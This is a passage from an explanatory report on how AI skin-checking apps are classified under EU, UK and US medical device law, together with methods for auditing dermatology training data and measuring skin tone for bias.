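Very little software of this kind falls into class I. The guidance's examples are an app that calculates fertile days to help users conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people with communication disorders. OpenRegulatory, in a newsletter, still calls the position of class I software "a mess", but an app that checks photos for disease is not a borderline case.

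The MDR has no separate class for products that laypeople use, but it requires the maker to design for their skills and tell them when to consult a professional. A class III device normally also needs a clinical investigation, and its maker must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. Outsiders had no such summary for Derm Assist.

### Derm Assist's Class I mark

Google announced Derm Assist's CE mark about a week before the MDR began to apply. Under the directive then in force, which had no equivalent of Rule 11, diagnostic software was in class IIa if it allowed "direct diagnosis" and usually in class I otherwise. Google described the output as a list of matching conditions that users could "then research further", which supported class I.

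This was open to challenge even under the old rules. The MHRA, whose regulations come from the same directive, considers software to make a direct diagnosis when it names the disease by itself, provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or is claimed to do a clinician's diagnostic work. For lay users, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. Google gave laypeople a list of likely diseases and advertised accuracy on a par with dermatologists.

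The timing had practical value because transitional rules allowed class I software that already had its declaration to stay on the EU market for several years, if the maker did not significantly change its design or purpose. Other companies were releasing skin classifiers in the same month. Gunasegaran, in *Advanced Human Imaging's smartphone-based derma AI gets CE mark*, describes one that covered 588 conditions, including all categories of skin cancer. Buyers can't tell from a CE mark alone how much scrutiny a product has had, but a mark for class IIa or above carries a notified body's four-digit number, which an ordinary class I software mark lacks.

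With the same list of 288 conditions, the app would now be in at least class IIa. Because the list could include melanoma, a notified body would have good grounds for class IIb if it saw the app as steering users towards care, or class III if it saw the app as diagnosing them. Google's statement that the tool was not a diagnosis might affect that choice, but it could not return the app to class I.

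### The AI Act and representative data

The EU AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it, so any version of the example app in class IIa or above would be high-risk. DORDA cites 2025 joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, under which the two laws apply at the same time.

Article 10 is the most important provision for an app with limited data. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is intended for. The Act sets no minimum percentage for any group, and whether the data are adequate depends on the intended purpose. If the example app's maker offers it to all adults, a dataset with very few photos of Fitzpatrick types V and VI will be hard to defend. If the maker excludes those types, the same dataset might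 pass. The maker can therefore either collect more data or narrow the claim, which is cheaper.

To find such gaps, a maker may need data on ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. They also delayed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The other date in many summaries, 2 December 2027, is for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and education. The European Parliament justified the delay by the need for standards and support measures. The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component", which doesn't help the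 example app because the app is itself the medical device. Lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act with far fewer direct duties, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that they left this proposal out of the final text.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses a grace period for systems already on the market. The duties apply to them only if the maker significantly changes the design after the start date. If retraining counted as a significant change, a maker who launches in early 2028 with little data on darker skin could have a reason not to retrain the model later. The MDR requires clinical evidence throughout, so the delay is no reason to put off testing.

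### Great Britain's older rules

British law has no equivalent of Rule 11. An app that analyses photos of skin is in class I unless it allows direct diagnosis, which puts it in class IIa. Even an app that names melanoma would not normally be classed higher than IIa.

Whether an app counts as a medical device can depend on small differences in wording. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop felt that "You may have this disease" leaves the decision with the user and so doesn't suggest a medical device, while "You have this disease" probably does. The maker of the example app shouldn't rely on this distinction, because most condition lists already say "may" and the MHRA's point about indicative diagnosis for lay users seems to cover them.

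The MHRA's guidance on intended purpose is more useful for drafting. In one example, a maker describes an AI tool as monitoring disease progression in "patients with diabetes" to show when they need referral for eye treatment, but the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The MHRA's improved version names trained optometrists as the users, limits patients to that age range and diabetes type, specifies the disease stage and compatible scanners, and sets minimums of 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity. The maker also has to list type 1 diabetes as a contraindication.

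For the example app, the same method would start from the maker's photos and limit the statement to the ages, skin tones and conditions those photos support. An optometrist can check such limits for each patient, but the app's users would have to check them on their own.

The MHRA expects the maker to weigh the benefits and risks of dividing the population into subgroups, state every exclusion explicitly and document foreseeable misuse. Someone with type VI skin using an app that excludes type VI is an obvious example. The agency also warns that past data alone often can't support the whole intended purpose. A maker can begin with a narrow statement and widen it later. The maker of the MHRA's gall bladder software planned a follow-up study of adults under 45 for this purpose. The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* repeats the agency's advice to publish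 the statement.

### The UK reforms

The current British classes are unlikely to last. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* describes a plan to move software, particularly AI, from class I to higher classes, probably following the IMDRF's approach. On 8 May 2026 the MHRA (2026) published draft regulations on what manufacturers must do before a device goes on sale. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* predicted that they would be adopted in late 2026, with revised classes and a route into Great Britain for devices authorised in the US, Canada or Australia.

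*MHRA publishes draft statutory instrument* (Hill, 2026) reports that the draft strengthens the requirements for software, but Qualio's *MHRA's 2026 devices reform* reports that the provisions specific to software were left for later. Qualio does mention a new pathway for approving planned software changes in advance, so the draft probably adds some general requirements and leaves the questions about AI unresolved.

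A National Commission took up those questions in its report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that makers self-declare many AI products as class I, which leaves the benefits and risks to patients poorly understood. It recommended a clearer definition of a medical device and a new classification system. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Anyone planning a class I launch in Great Britain should budget for an approved body as well.

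EU law may change too. The European Commission has proposed amending the MDR to match software classes more closely to clinical risk, but Rule 11 applies for now.

### Two published statements compared

dermanostic's *Medical Device* gives the intended purpose of a German teledermatology service's mobile and web apps, both in class IIa. A page headed *EU Intended purpose* describes an image-analysis tool for health care providers.

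| Part | dermanostic web app | Clinician-only tool |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patients and medical professionals | Health care providers |
| Patients | People with skin areas that may be diseased; no ages or skin types given | People with visible skin abnormalities, "across all age groups, skin types, and demographics" |
| Input | Photos and a medical history form | Photos |
| Output | A structured record for a medical professional | Measurements of signs such as redness and scaling, and a spread of possible diseases |
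| Who interprets the photo | The professional | The software, then the professional |
| Limit on the result | None in the statement | Never to be used to confirm a diagnosis |

The web app is in class IIa even though its statement covers collecting and sending information, with no automated opinion on the photo. An app that gives an opinion to a patient on their own would be hard to place in a lower class. The dermanostic mobile app also contains articles about skin diseases and a cosmetic skin-type check, which the company lists separately as features without a medical purpose. The example app's maker could separate its general articles in the same way.

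The clinician tool's output is close to what Derm Assist gave the public. The clinician tool's statement describes the result as one element of a wider clinical assessment, which makes sense when a clinician is doing the assessment. If the maker of the example app copied that sentence, it would refer to an assessment that most users can't carry out. The claim to cover all skin types and all skin diseases would also need very broad evidence. dermanostic's statement doesn't specify ages or skin types, and the MHRA would take that to mean it covers everyone.

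### Classes for each output

These are the most likely classifications for a version of the example app that analyses photos of any skin problem, including moles. The EU column is based on Rule 11 and the illustrative table, and the British column is based on the current rules.

| Output | EU | Great Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Not a device if everyone sees the same material; at least IIa if the app matches it to the photo | Not a device, or class I if the app matches it to the photo | Arguably a device if the app matches it to the photo |
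| Condition list | IIb or III | IIa, though some makers would argue for I | Probably class II, through De Novo |
| Urgency advice | IIb, with a case for III | Probably I | De Novo |
| Cancer risk flag | III, with a weaker case for IIb | Probably IIa | De Novo |
| Named diagnosis | III if it covers cancers | IIa | De Novo at best, possibly class III |

US and EU rules differ most for apps that rely on typed answers. In the US, the FDA probably exercises enforcement discretion over a symptom checker that only asks questions. In the EU, the same product is in class IIa or higher, because Rule 11 classifies software by the decision its information supports, whether or not it analyses images. A company that has sold a questionnaire in the US without FDA review may need a notified body to assess it before selling it in the EU.

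Replacing a diagnosis with urgency advice has different effects in each jurisdiction. In Great Britain, it may move the app from class IIa to class I and remove the outside audit. In the EU, it might lower the app from class III to class IIb, but a notified body would still be involved. In the US, it could increase the evidence the maker needs, because the advice is more directive.

The maker could also try to lower the European class by limiting the app to rashes and excluding moles and other single spots. If the remaining conditions were all non-serious, the app would fall in class IIa under the table even if it named a diagnosis. But some rashes are signs of dangerous illness, and people will photograph their moles anyway. The exclusion would be credible only if the app detected moles and gave no assessment of them, and the maker would have to test that function too.

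Excluding darker skin, however, would not change the class in any of the three systems. The classes depend on what a wrong answer could do to a patient, and a missed melanoma is as dangerous on type VI skin as on type I. An app with hardly any photos of dark skin can therefore have the same class as one with thousands, and someone would have to check the maker's data to find the difference.

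## Auditing the training data for missing groups

The maker of a skin app has to examine its training photos before deciding whom the app is for. An underrepresented group is one that forms a much smaller share of the data than of the intended users. An audit for such groups has five steps:

1. List every source of photos, with who took them, where and on what equipment.
2. Remove duplicates and look for sources that overlap.
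3. Count what remains by skin tone, condition, age, body site and camera, in combination.
4. Compare the counts with the people who will use the app.
5. Check whether the labels are equally reliable in every group.

Early audits of skin image data found little information on skin tone. In *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets*, Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues (2021) reviewed 70 studies of AI for skin disease. Only seven gave any information on skin tone, and four of those had no images of Fitzpatrick types V and VI, the two darkest. About three quarters of the images were private, so outsiders could not check them. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) examined 21 open datasets with 106,950 images. They found skin type information for only 2,436 images, of which ten showed type V skin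 and one showed type VI. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, a later review of 54 public collections, also found that skin type was seldom recorded.

A much larger audit used predictions to fill in the missing records. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) pooled 29 public datasets into Skinmap, an atlas of 1,135,082 images. The atlas covers only public data, so it can't show what is in any one company's private collection, but its makers had to take most of the steps that an app maker would.

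### Listing the sources

Two collections supply 72% of Skinmap's images. One is the 2024 release of the ISIC archive, a large skin cancer collection, with 401,059 tiles from total-body photographs. The other is Derm1M, with 412,038 images from educational material on the web. The collections that most resemble what the example app will receive are PAD-UFES-20, with 2,298 smartphone photos from Brazil, and SCIN, with 5,033 contributions from American internet users. Together they make up less than 1% of Skinmap. A company could train on all of Skinmap and truthfully advertise more than a million images, though patients probably took very few of them.

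For each source, the maker should record the country, the setting, the dates, the equipment, how the diagnosis was made and who judged the skin tone. It should also record the number of people, because one patient can contribute many photos. Wen and colleagues examined 21 datasets, and only eight reported the number of people. Those eight had 48,419 images of 5,130 people, or more than nine images per person. Only 14 of the 21 listed a country of origin. Eleven of these drew solely on Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa.

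### Duplicates and overlapping datasets

Duplicates inflate the counts, so the maker should remove them before counting. Skinmap's makers did this with identifiers, such as the image and patient numbers in each dataset. This method catches a photo that a hospital released twice under the same number, but it misses one that two websites copied under different names.

Skinmap's count of 1,135,082 "unique" images is too high because it includes duplicates. It keeps 16,574 images from Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset compiled from online dermatology atlases. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) kept only 11,394 of that dataset's 16,577 images after using the results of a separate audit for near-identical pictures. Skinmap also counts the 4,000 images of SkinCAP, which Gröger and colleagues themselves conclude is a subset of Fitzpatrick17k.

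Removing duplicates can also shrink some groups more than others. Li and colleagues worked mainly with 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k images on which dermatologists had marked clinical signs. Removing duplicates cut the images of light skin (types I and II) by 23%, from 1,524 to 1,176, and those of dark skin (types V and VI) by 43%, from 424 to 242. One possible reason for the difference is that the atlases reuse the same few photographs of dark skin. A count made before removing duplicates would have overstated how many distinct images of dark skin the dataset held.

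Overlap between datasets also undermines testing. Developers are supposed to test a finished model on data from another source, which is called an external test. Daneshjou and colleagues found that only 14 of 57 studies that built a new algorithm had done so. Gröger and colleagues suggest that some external tests aren't really external. They converted each image into 1,024 numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers, and compared the datasets by the averages and spreads of those numbers. Some pairs of datasets were nearly identical by this measure, including Fitzpatrick17k and SkinCAP; Derm1M and a set of images from medical papers; and one ISIC challenge set and the archive of the New York hospital behind it.

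If the example app's maker trained on Fitzpatrick17k and then reported results on SkinCAP as an external test, the test would include images the model had already seen in training. A short distance between two datasets is a reason to compare their images directly, but it doesn't prove that they share photos, because datasets from two clinics with similar patients and cameras could also look alike. The maker should also keep all photos of one person in either the training set or the test set, not both.

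### Counting in combination

Gröger and colleagues wanted to count images by group, but most of the images lacked the labels they needed. They trained 11 image models on the pooled data and combined their outputs. They then fitted simple classifiers on the images that had labels for skin type, age, sex, body region or origin, and used the classifiers to predict the missing labels. This raised the share of images with a skin type label by 97.1 percentage points, which means fewer than 3% had one originally.

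By this method, types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images in the atlas, or about 66,000, and children make up 3.0%. Google's Derm Assist covered 288 conditions, and 66,000 images spread evenly over that many would leave only about 230 for each. Four age bands would reduce that to 57, and five body regions to 11. The maker would then still have to separate phone photos from the rest.

Real images are not spread evenly. *LesionTABE* (2026), a study of fairness in skin AI, gives counts for two datasets with skin type labels:

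| Dataset and condition | Types I to IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k, malignant | 1,952 | 146 | 60 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, eczema | 468 | 37 | 27 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, psoriasis | 583 | 67 | 24 |
| PAD-UFES-20, malignant | 1,084 | 5 | 1 |

The 60 malignant images of type VI skin have to cover every kind of skin cancer in the dataset, and some may be near-duplicates. Dividing them between two age bands and five body regions would leave an average of six images per combination. The Brazilian set has only one image of type VI skin, and no other image there resembles what a person with type VI skin and skin cancer would send to the example app.

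Body site matters because melanoma in people with dark skin often appears on the palms, on the soles or under a nail. Gröger and colleagues found a gap around nail disease by counting labels and by looking for empty regions in a map of the images. A maker who counted only by skin tone could have many photos of type VI skin and still have none of the sites where melanoma is most likely. SkinVision excludes some of these sites, and Skin Analytics excludes all of them.

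Children with dark skin are the least represented group. Gröger and colleagues call the number of such images "effectively empty", though one of their 29 datasets, PASSION, has 4,145 images from a project on children's skin disease in sub-Saharan Africa. But PASSION concentrates on eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo, so a maker who relied on it would have few images of other childhood rashes.

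New public releases have done little to fill these gaps. Gröger and colleagues tracked the share of standard disease codes that had at least some images in each year. For skin types I and II, that share is still growing, though more slowly than before, while for types V and VI it has stayed close to zero. They also measured how much each year's new images differed from those already public, using a random redraw of the old images as a baseline. In recent years the new images were barely more novel than the redraw, except in 2024, when the total-body photographs were added. Almost all of those photographs show adults with type II or III skin, so the maker of the example app would probably gain more from a few hundred photos of specific missing conditions than from the next large archive.

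### What predicted skin types can support

Skinmap's figure of 5.8% rests almost entirely on predictions that are only moderately accurate. Gröger and colleagues scored their model on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare skin types count as much as common ones. It scored 0.57 on the six types separately and 0.75 after they merged the types into broader groups. On the Brazilian phone photos, which were not in its training data, it scored only 0.29, against 0.20 for random guessing.

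Most errors were between neighbouring types, such as V and VI. In a comparison on 150 images, five dermatologists agreed with the model's predicted attributes more than they agreed with each other. These results support the broad finding that dark skin is scarce in the archive.

Gröger and colleagues also conclude that the unlabelled images are no more diverse than the originally labelled ones, because the predicted shares match those among the labelled images, where children, for instance, are 2.8%. This argument is weaker, since a model that learned from the labelled images will tend to reproduce their proportions. Some agreement was therefore likely even if the unlabelled images were more diverse.

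Predicted skin types are least useful for small cells. If the model misread 2% of the atlas's lighter-skinned images as type V or VI, about 21,000 wrong images would end up in a group of 66,000, and a cell for type VI melanoma on the foot could consist mostly of errors. A maker can reasonably use predicted types to decide where to look and what to collect. Before a maker relies on a cell to justify including a group in the intended use, someone should check its images by hand or, better, ask the people in the photos. The choice of scale also affects the result and is covered in the next section.

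### Comparing the data with the intended users

Gröger and colleagues compared their totals with a global baseline for dermatologist visits, which they built from outpatient records, study cohorts and world population figures. Skin types V and VI make up 43.8% of that baseline but 5.8% of the images, and children make up 31.2% of the baseline but 3.0% of the images.

A maker needs a baseline for its own users, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline it picks. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.6% of Americans have type V skin and 9% have type VI, or 12.6% combined, and warn that this may be too low. Skinmap's share of dark skin is less than half of that American figure and less than a seventh of the global baseline. An app for Nigeria would need a far higher share than either. A matching share is not enough by itself, because a dataset of 1,000 photos with the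 American proportions has only 126 of dark skin to cover every condition.

Age needs the same audit. If the app is for adults only, a lack of children in the data is a reason to exclude them from its intended use, though some parents will use it for their children anyway.

The maker also has to compare which conditions appear in the training data, and how often, with those among users. Most public archives came from cancer clinics and contain little except moles and tumours. SCIN contains photos from people who were not selected by diagnosis. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how advertisements invited American adults searching for skin problems on their phones to contribute one to three photos. More than half of the contributors who gave a duration had noticed the problem within the past week, and 89% of the conditions were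 allergic, infectious or inflammatory.

| Dataset | Source | Types V and VI | Cancers and precancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | Online dermatology atlases | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Brazilian patients, by smartphone | 0.7% | 79.2% |
| SCIN | US adults searching the web | 16.4% by self-report, 5.8% by dermatologists' estimate | 1.4% |

Both SCIN figures describe the same dataset. Only half of the contributors reported their own skin type, which could explain part of the difference, but the method of measurement also matters. On the ten-shade Monk scale, fewer than 1.5% of contributions fell in the three darkest shades.

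SCIN is the public dataset that best matches the users of a rash checker, but it has gaps. Two thirds of the contributors who gave their sex were women, and people aged 70 or over were about 3% of those who gave an age, compared with 11% of Americans. Ward and colleagues also deleted photos that might show children, for safety reasons. SCIN is nearly useless for a mole checker because it includes so few cancers. Dermatologists could assign a condition to 2,835 contributions, of which 1.4%, or about 38, were cancers or precancers. If dark skin were as common among those 38 as in the whole dataset, two of them would be on type V or VI skin.

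Other datasets built to widen coverage have similar limits. DDI, from Stanford, has biopsy-confirmed diagnoses across all six skin types, but only 656 images. DermaCon-IN adds 5,450 images from India, mostly of infections, inflammation and pigment disorders. SCIN, PASSION, DDI and DermaCon-IN together supply about 1.3% of Skinmap. They are more useful to the example app than that share suggests, because they contain rashes and darker skin that the big archives lack. But a maker that wants its app to flag cancer on dark skin will have to collect its own photos.

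### Checking the labels

A photo is useful for training only if its label is right, and labels can be wrong more often in one group than in another. The simplest check is to see how each diagnosis was confirmed. Daneshjou and colleagues found that 36 of 56 studies involving skin cancer had biopsy results for every cancer. Dermatologists remove about seven or eight suspicious spots for each melanoma they find, so a panel that labels photos by eye will probably label some harmless moles as melanomas.

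Doctors seldom biopsy rashes, so the labels depend on what a dermatologist can see. In SCIN, three dermatologists with photos and the contributor's full answers could suggest a diagnosis for 93% of cases, while a single dermatologist with only photos could do so for 59%. Ward and colleagues warn against treating these labels as clinical diagnoses.

This affects dark skin most when the sign is redness. Redness is a main visible sign of infection, burns and early pressure sores, but on Fitzpatrick types V and VI it often looks purple, brown or grey, as *CAMEO* (2026) explains. Doctors miss it on dark skin even in person, and they score inflammatory disease as milder than it is. People who label photos are likely to miss it too.

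Li and colleagues tested for this in SkinCon, a set of labels in which dermatologists marked the presence or absence of 48 clinical signs on images from Fitzpatrick17k. They compared light and dark skin within the same disease, so that a different mix of diseases could not explain the result. Annotators were far less likely to mark redness on dark skin (odds ratio 0.17). At that ratio, if they marked redness in half of the photos of a disease on light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of those on dark skin. They marked darkened and lightened patches more often on dark skin (odds ratios 6.2 and 4.5). Raised bumps and scale, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

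A model trained on these labels reproduced the same pattern. On images it had not seen, it predicted redness less often on dark skin (odds ratio 0.25), although it was not given anyone's skin type. In the example app, a model like this could rate an infected wound as less urgent on a person with type VI skin than on a person with type II. The maker would not find this undertriage by checking the model against the same labels, because the model and the labels would agree.

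Software that looks for label errors did not help much either. Li and colleagues tried three such methods on images where SkinCon had marked redness as absent but another group of dermatologists had mentioned it in a caption. All three did worse than guessing from the name of the disease. When annotators had marked redness as present, one method was also three to four times as likely to flag the label as a probable mistake on dark skin as on light skin. A maker who accepted its corrections could delete some of the few redness labels on images of dark skin.

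Li and colleagues couldn't tell which images have the wrong label. They looked for direct evidence of missed redness in the captions, but only 109 images were suitable and the result was inconclusive. Some of the extra pigment labels may be accurate, because inflammation leaves dark marks more often on darker skin. The evidence comes from one dataset and one model. Still, the redness gap is large, it persisted with a second set of skin type labels, and it fits what doctors know about examining dark skin.

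Buying 10,000 new images of dark skin would not fix this if the example app's maker had the same kind of annotators label them in the same way, because the model would still learn to overlook redness. Li and colleagues suggest reporting the odds ratio between dark and light skin for every sign, and describing colour signs in the annotators' instructions as they look on dark skin. The maker could also get labels for at least a sample from clinicians who examined the patients in person, because a second panel looking at the same photos may miss the same things.

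The maker should keep these findings with the data, because whoever retrains the model may have had no part in the audit. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible format. An entry such as "redness labelled from photos only" would show that the redness labels need checking on dark skin before retraining.

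## Choosing a measure of skin tone

A claim that an app works on "all skin tones" means little unless the maker says how it measured skin tone. For the SCIN photos, self-reports and dermatologists' estimates gave very different shares of dark skin, and a maker could honestly quote either figure. Researchers disagree about which scale to use and whether to rate people in person, rate their photos or ask them to rate themselves.

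### What each measure is for

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist, devised the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) in 1975 to set the first dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients taking a drug that makes skin more sensitive to it. He asked them how they burned and tanned. *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* notes that he developed the questions for "persons with white skin". Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, came later. According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, the scale classifies types I to IV by the skin's response to sun, but types V and VI by pigmentation or ethnic origin.

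"FST" now covers two different measurements. A clinician who follows the original method asks how the patient's skin would react to unprotected sun. Type I always burns and never tans, and type VI never burns. Someone labelling an archive usually guesses the type from the colour of the skin in a photo.

The Monk Skin Tone scale (MST) measures only visible colour. Sociologist Ellis Monk developed its ten swatches, and Google has adopted the scale to check its image products for bias. A rater compares the swatches with someone's skin, or a photo of it, and picks the closest.

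A colorimeter touches the skin, shines light on it and measures the colour of the reflected light. It gives three values: L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white); a* runs from green to red; and b* runs from blue to yellow. A reading takes a few seconds, but the person has to be present.

The individual typology angle (ITA) condenses two of those numbers into one:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

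The last part converts radians to degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026) lists six ranges: very light (above 55 degrees), light (41 to 55), intermediate (28 to 41), tan (10 to 28), brown (−30 to 10) and dark (below −30). Developers often treat these as types I to VI. L* and b* can come from a colorimeter or from the pixels of a photo, and the two sources give very different results.

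Suppose the woman with the mark on her calf photographs it indoors, and the healthy skin around it has an L* of 45 and a b* of 15. (45 − 50)/15 is −0.33, which gives an ITA of −18 degrees, or brown. She switches on a brighter lamp and retakes the photo. L* rises to 53, (53 − 50)/15 is 0.2, and the ITA becomes +11 degrees, or tan. Her skin is the same, but the usual conversion now puts her in type IV instead of type V, so an audit that counts types V and VI as dark skin would no longer include her.

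The formula makes this worse for brown skin than for pale skin. With b* at 15, one extra unit of lightness adds almost 4 degrees when L* is near 50, but only about 1.4 degrees when L* is 70. A change of lamp that hardly matters for pale skin can therefore move brown skin into another category. A colorimeter avoids the problem because it supplies its own light.

### How well raters and instruments agree

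The most useful comparison for skin AI comes from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 adults, 10 to 12 in each Fitzpatrick type, and examined 1,329 sites on their skin. About half the sites were moles or other spots, and half were clear skin. Two people independently rated the sites with MST and with a 138-swatch Pantone guide. In 47 of the patients, staff also took three colorimeter readings at each clear site.

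The two raters' MST scores had a weighted kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest, at 0.80, on the abdomen, forearm and inner upper arm. It was lower with the Pantone guide, at 0.45 for depth of colour and 0.37 for undertone, probably because raters had so many similar swatches to choose from. The three colorimeter readings agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98 on a comparable scale.

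Weir and colleagues also used a colorimeter to check whether the categories on each scale matched distinct colours. MST did slightly better than Pantone, and FST did worst, but neighbouring categories overlapped heavily on all three. The mix of patients in FST type IV helps to explain why FST did worst. Of the ten, four were White, two were Black, one was Asian, one was American Indian and two gave another race. They tan in similar ways, but there is no reason to expect their skin to be the same colour.

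Two raters in one clinic are a favourable case for agreement. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) had three people rate photos of the foreheads and cheeks of 90 hospital patients in San Francisco. Each rater was consistent when rating the same photo again, but weighted kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.29 to 0.64, with almost no difference between FST and MST. The raters largely put the patients in the same order from light to dark but disagreed about where on the scale each belonged.

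Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, gave their annotators reference pictures and a ten-page protocol for rating faces with MST. They chose the same shade 38.8% of the time and came within one shade 88% of the time on a sample of 1,000 people. A single MST rating is therefore best read as accurate to about one shade either way, which a maker can allow for by reporting results by groups of shades.

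Agreement between raters is probably lower on the photos that a skin app handles, because many dermatology images show only a patch of skin, and *Skin Deep* (2023) found that people agreed less about patches than about faces. Raters may also be judging different things. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) describes photographers who rated the skin they could see in the image, while some dermatologists tried to infer the person's skin tone under clothing, away from the sun. Either can be sensible to record, but the maker has to tell the raters which one it wants. For the example app, visible colour around the spot matters more because that is what the model receives.

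Two instruments can each be consistent and still give different readings. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the forehead skin of 52 people with the Delfin colorimeter that the New York team had used and a cheaper spectrophotometer, the Nix Spectro 2. Repeated readings agreed at 0.99 for the Delfin and 0.97 for the Nix, but the Nix gave ITA values about 36 degrees lower on average, enough to move a person by one or two categories. One participant who reported type I skin got a Nix reading of −32 degrees, which is classed as dark.

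The difference affects who counts as having very dark skin. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance on devices that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, uses an ITA of −50 degrees or below as its cut-off for some of the darkest participants. Two of the 52 people met that cut-off when measured with the Delfin, and nine did when measured with the Nix. The team had only one unit of each device, so a faulty Nix could explain part of the gap, although earlier researchers also got surprisingly dark readings from Nix devices.

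### Estimating skin tone from photos

Most archives contain no skin measurements, so developers try to estimate skin tone from the images. Weir and colleagues tested this by calculating ITA from the pixels of photos taken through a dermoscope and comparing it with the colorimeter's value for the same site. They found almost no agreement (0.00 to 0.19, depending on the lighting mode).

The researchers also asked a crowd to label Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) from the dermoscope images. The 1,327 participants took a tutorial, then used an annotation app that offered prizes for accuracy. Their majority label matched the dermatologist's in 55.8% of cases. Agreement was highest for type VI (79.6%) and type I (74.2%), and lowest for type IV (36.1%). Part of the disagreement arose because the dermatologists had relied on patients' answers about burning and tanning, which a photo doesn't show.

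Photos can distort skin tone ratings even when the rater has already seen the patient. One of the New York raters scored clear skin again from whole-body photos at least four weeks after the clinic visit. In photos taken under ordinary white light, the rater chose shades that were on average 0.70 of an MST step lighter than in the clinic. Ratings from photos taken under cross-polarised light, which cuts glare, were only 0.15 of a step darker. Agreement with the clinic ratings was lowest on the sole of the foot, which matters for finding melanoma on dark skin.

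In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) tested the individual typology angle (ITA) on smartphone photos, the test that matters most for phone apps. They cropped 920 patches of healthy skin from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian smartphone collection, and treated the dermatologists' Fitzpatrick skin type labels as correct. Applying the standard cut-offs to each patch's ITA gave the right type for 22.9% of patches. Always guessing type II, the most common type, would have been right for 51.3%.

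| Dermatologist's label | ITA range assigned to that type | Average ITA in the photos | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Above 55° | 49.0° | 110 |
| Type II | 41° to 55° | 44.9° | 472 |
| Type III | 28° to 41° | 42.9° | 277 |
| Type IV | 10° to 28° | 43.9° | 46 |
| Type V | −30° to 10° | 30.9° | 12 |
| Type VI | Below −30° | −19.2° | 3 |

Type II is the only skin type whose average falls within its own range. On average, a patch of type V skin would be labelled type III, so a developer who used these cut-offs to count dark skin would miss most of it. Some individual errors were larger, with a patch of type I skin in shadow labelled type V and a patch of type V skin under bright light labelled type I.

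The method also got all three type VI patches wrong, but this is almost no evidence of how it performs on type VI skin. PAD-UFES-20 labels only one photo as type VI, so the three patches probably come from the same picture. There is strong evidence that the method fails on types I to III, which make up 859 of the patches, but only weak evidence that it fails for people with darker skin, the group an audit is usually trying to find.

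Part of the mismatch arises because FST doesn't measure colour. Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025), in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, avoided this problem by using 10,000 computer-generated images with known amounts of melanin, the main skin pigment, under 18 lighting conditions. They defined the types by melanin rather than by people's memory of sunburn. The ITA cut-offs still scored only 0.27 to 0.29, averaged across the six types, compared with about 0.17 for random guessing. With the best of three methods for picking out healthy skin, melanin alone explained half of the variation in ITA, and melanin and lighting together explained 72%. A neural network trained on the labels scored 0.72, but it was tested only on more images from the same generator.

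### Arguments over the scales

FST has good arguments in its favour. Doctors use it to choose a dose of light treatment, and researchers use it widely in studies of skin cancer. Most skin datasets that record skin type at all use FST, so a maker who abandons it can't compare new results with old ones. A *Reply* to critics of a study of wearable heart rate sensors also disputes the claim that FST is only weakly related to skin colour. It traces the critics' references for that claim to a single study of 43 Thai volunteers, and cites several other studies in which visual ratings tracked instrument readings.

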